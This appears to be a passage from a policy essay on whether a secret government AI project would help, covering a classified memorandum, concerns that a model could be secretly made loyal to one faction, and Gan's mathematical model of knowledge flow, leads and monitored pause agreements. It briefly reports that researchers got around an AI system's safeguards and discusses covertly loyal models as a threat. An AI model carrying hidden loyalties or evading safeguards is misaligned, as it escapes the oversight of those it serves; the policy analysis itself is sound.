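A secret project would also have fewer critics able to find its mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, not the government or Anthropic, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. The June memorandum requires rigorous testing, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* calls a departure from earlier guidance. But agencies would be judging systems they wanted to use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays lip service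 to civil liberties. Part of the policy is in a classified annex.

Forethought's main fear is that someone could secretly make a powerful model loyal to one person or faction. If there were only one project, few independent experts would be able to notice. In a podcast interview with Qureshi, Forethought's Rose Hadshar suggested giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that none had a monopoly. This could be done even if the project were classified, but courts and legislators often struggle to get access to secret programmes.

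### How much a lead depends on the flow of knowledge

The benefit of secrecy depends on how much of a rival's progress comes from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, represents this in a mathematical model of two countries, in which the follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = a_B e^(γ_B t) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at about speed a_B and accelerates as computing capacity grows (at rate γ_B) and as better models help with research (φ). The second term is knowledge flowing from the leader, whose capability is F. Each month the follower gains a fraction δ of the gap between them, and the flow stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

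Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the six-month lead because the flow shrinks as the gap closes. To fit both numbers, δ must be about 10.6 percent a month, and the flow must provide 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share. Gan's simpler calculation, which assumes constant speeds, gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

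With constant speeds it is also easy to see what happens when the flow changes and the leader keeps going. The gap settles at

G* = (ν − a) / δ

where ν is the leader's speed and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and the follower's own research provides 0.2 units. If δ is 0.133, the flow provides the other 0.8 when the gap is six units, so the follower stays exactly six months behind. Changing only δ gives these leads:

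| Flow of knowledge from the leader | Lead after one year | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 3.1 months | 3 months |
| Unchanged | 6 months | 6 months |
| Cut by a quarter | 7.4 months | 8 months |
| Cut by half | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| Stopped | 15.6 months | keeps growing |

No classification rule could stop the flow completely, because the flow includes published papers and open models as well as distillation, hiring and theft. A secret project would end distillation of its newest models and make hiring much harder, but we can only guess how much of δ that would remove.

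The table also assumes that neither side's own research changes speed. If secrecy halved the flow but slowed the leader by 40 percent, from 1 to 0.6 units a month, the gap would still settle at six units. It would also settle at six if secrecy halved the flow and the leader kept its speed, but the follower tripled its own research to 0.6 units a month, perhaps because the project had alarmed the follower's government.

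A follower that relies on its own research is also more dangerous to a leader that wants to pause. In Gan's full model, halving the flow of knowledge to the follower lengthens the time it needs to catch a paused leader from 12 months to 14.9. If the follower does enough extra research to make up for the lost knowledge, that time falls to 7.6 months. Restrictions on chips, modeled as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, lengthen it to 13.3 months. Gan does not include the cost of any of these policies.

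Gan mainly examines an agreement between the two countries to pause together, which secrecy could make harder to reach. Each side has to be able to detect a secret advance by the other in time to respond. That time shrinks during a pause, because both sides keep adding computing power that they could use to advance faster. With Gan's illustrative numbers, both countries have reason to keep to a pause until about month 19. If monitoring costs twice as much, they have no reason to start one. A classified project would probably be more expensive to monitor than a company that sells its models.
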